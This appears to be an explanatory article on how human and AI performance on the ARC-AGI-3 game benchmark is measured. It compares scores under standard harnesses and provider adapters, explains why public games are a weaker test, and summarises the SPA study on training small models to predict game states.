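About ten members of the public played each game once, without preparation. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that h was at first the second-best player's count on each level. In April 2026 it became the median count among players who completed the level, partly because one lucky run could otherwise set an unreasonable standard.

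When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one. Across the 25 public games, players finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only 2 of 14 completed another. An average person would therefore score well below 100% across all the games.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. *ARC-AGI-3*, which describes the revised scoring, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as the best model at release, with 0.50%. An agent that matched people on the first level of one in ten six-level games, and completed nothing else, would score about the same as Opus 4.6.

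Progress was slow at first. The Foundation analysed 160 runs by two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both still scored below 1%. Opus 4.8 then reached about 1.4%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the Foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with different software around the same model.

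That software, called a *harness*, passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

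| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, even the lowest setting scored 96.7%. A reliable memory of what it had already worked out was apparently much of what Astra lacked under the standard harness. The robot that kept opening the same drawer had a similar problem.

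*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already seen this effect in July. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and compressed its history.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. However, the standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

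Scores under standard conditions rose again in the results released in December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100% with a provider adapter. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. The research group Tufa Labs won the Foundation's separate competition for open-source systems that can run offline, with a score of 72.56%.

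### Why public games are a weaker test

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The Foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. Games used in the commercial tests could leak because they pass through outside companies' systems, so the Foundation guards the competition games more tightly.

The public games are easier by design. In a post titled *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the held-back ones. Developers can also study the public games in advance. To make this point, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recordings of human players. The program has learned nothing about the games, and its recordings would be useless in a new one.

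Designing a harness around known games can cause a milder version of the same problem. Researchers at Duke University built one using three public games, and the Foundation then tested it on others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. The high score shows that the model could read the game and send valid moves, so neither was its main difficulty. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness, which shows that a strategy that works in one game may not help in the next.

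Perfect scores on public games should therefore be interpreted cautiously. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public set in July 2026, when commercial models scored much lower in official tests. *Schema* (2026) also evaluates its agent on the public games, because the others are not available for general academic use. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the held-back games, so they are much stronger evidence that a system can handle games it has not seen.

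### What the scores cannot show about imitation

Astra's training combined imitation with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not published scores for a version trained with only one of them. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% could come from better examples, more reinforcement learning, a larger model or a mixture of these. Developers may also have trained models on similar games. The Foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used their colour codes although the prompt did not mention them.

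The games also provide some reward, because an agent can tell when it has completed a level. The next level uses many of the same rules, so after its first success the agent has good evidence of what winning looks like. The opening level comes closest to reward-free exploration, but it counts least towards the score. People also designed every game for people to solve, so a model trained on human writing may make good guesses about the goal. A goal that no person would think of could be much harder to find.

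The scores show that a model first trained by imitation can discover the rules and goals of games it has no demonstrations for. But ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so this result may not carry over to open-ended settings such as a household.

Learning how the environment responds, which demonstrations alone often leave unclear, may have helped Astra. Its notes reduced each game to compact rules, with the positions of objects and the effects of each control. In a separate test that let it write and run code, Astra built a solver for a maze with moving guards and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

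### Training a model to predict what happens next

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the value of this knowledge with much smaller models. They used three puzzles: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes; and a small Sudoku.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve a puzzle on a single attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in eight attempts. Chen and colleagues call this *exploration collapse*. It did not happen in two environments that describe situations in everyday language. In Sokoban, where the board is a block of symbols, one model was worse at predicting the next symbol than random guessing.

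The method, SPA, first adds the coordinates of important objects to the board. The model then plays, and before each move it describes the current board and predicts the next one. SPA replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true boards, trains the model on the corrected text, and then applies reinforcement learning. The model receives no expert demonstrations at any stage.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of puzzles solved on a single attempt, and the second is the percentage solved at least once in eight attempts.

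| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL with coordinates and a reward for accurate predictions | 44.5 / 50.0 | 37.7 / 43.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL with coordinates | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

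Success in Sokoban rose from 25.6% to 59.8%, and the coordinates account for 27 of those 34 points. Prediction training added 7 points for single attempts and almost 16 for eight attempts. Without the coordinates, it still raised success from 25.6% to 36.3%. In FrozenLake, prediction training added 43 points for single attempts.

Two further tests suggest that the content of the predictions matters. When the researchers hid the boards in the training text but kept the plans and moves, the extra training brought no benefit, so copying its own earlier moves does not explain the model's improvement. When they trained it on its own descriptions of the board, which were often wrong, its single-attempt success rate in Sokoban was 39.2%, lower than with coordinates but no prediction training.

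Success also depended on the source of the experience, falling to 20.2% with data from random moves. Random play may reach too few useful situations, but this data also had one fixed sentence in place of the model's reasoning, which could have caused part of the drop.

After prediction training, the model's success rate in Sokoban had dropped from 16.3% to 8.3%, so judging it at that point would have been misleading. It overtook the others only after reinforcement learning. Its prediction accuracy rose during that stage, but only from 31.9% to 46.6%. A rough understanding of the environment was apparently enough to improve the search.

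SPA also narrowed exploration in one sense. In Sokoban, a stronger SPA run visited 25 different states, compared with 40 for a weaker ordinary run, but the share of those states on a successful path was 48%, up from 12.5%. Chen and colleagues describe this as more useful exploration, but part of the increase is automatic, because a model that succeeds more often will have more of its states on successful paths.

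These results come from single training runs, mostly on small puzzles, and SPA relies on exact information from the simulator. The model's learning was also specific to each game. After training on Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles in one attempt, slightly below the 17.2% it solved without training.
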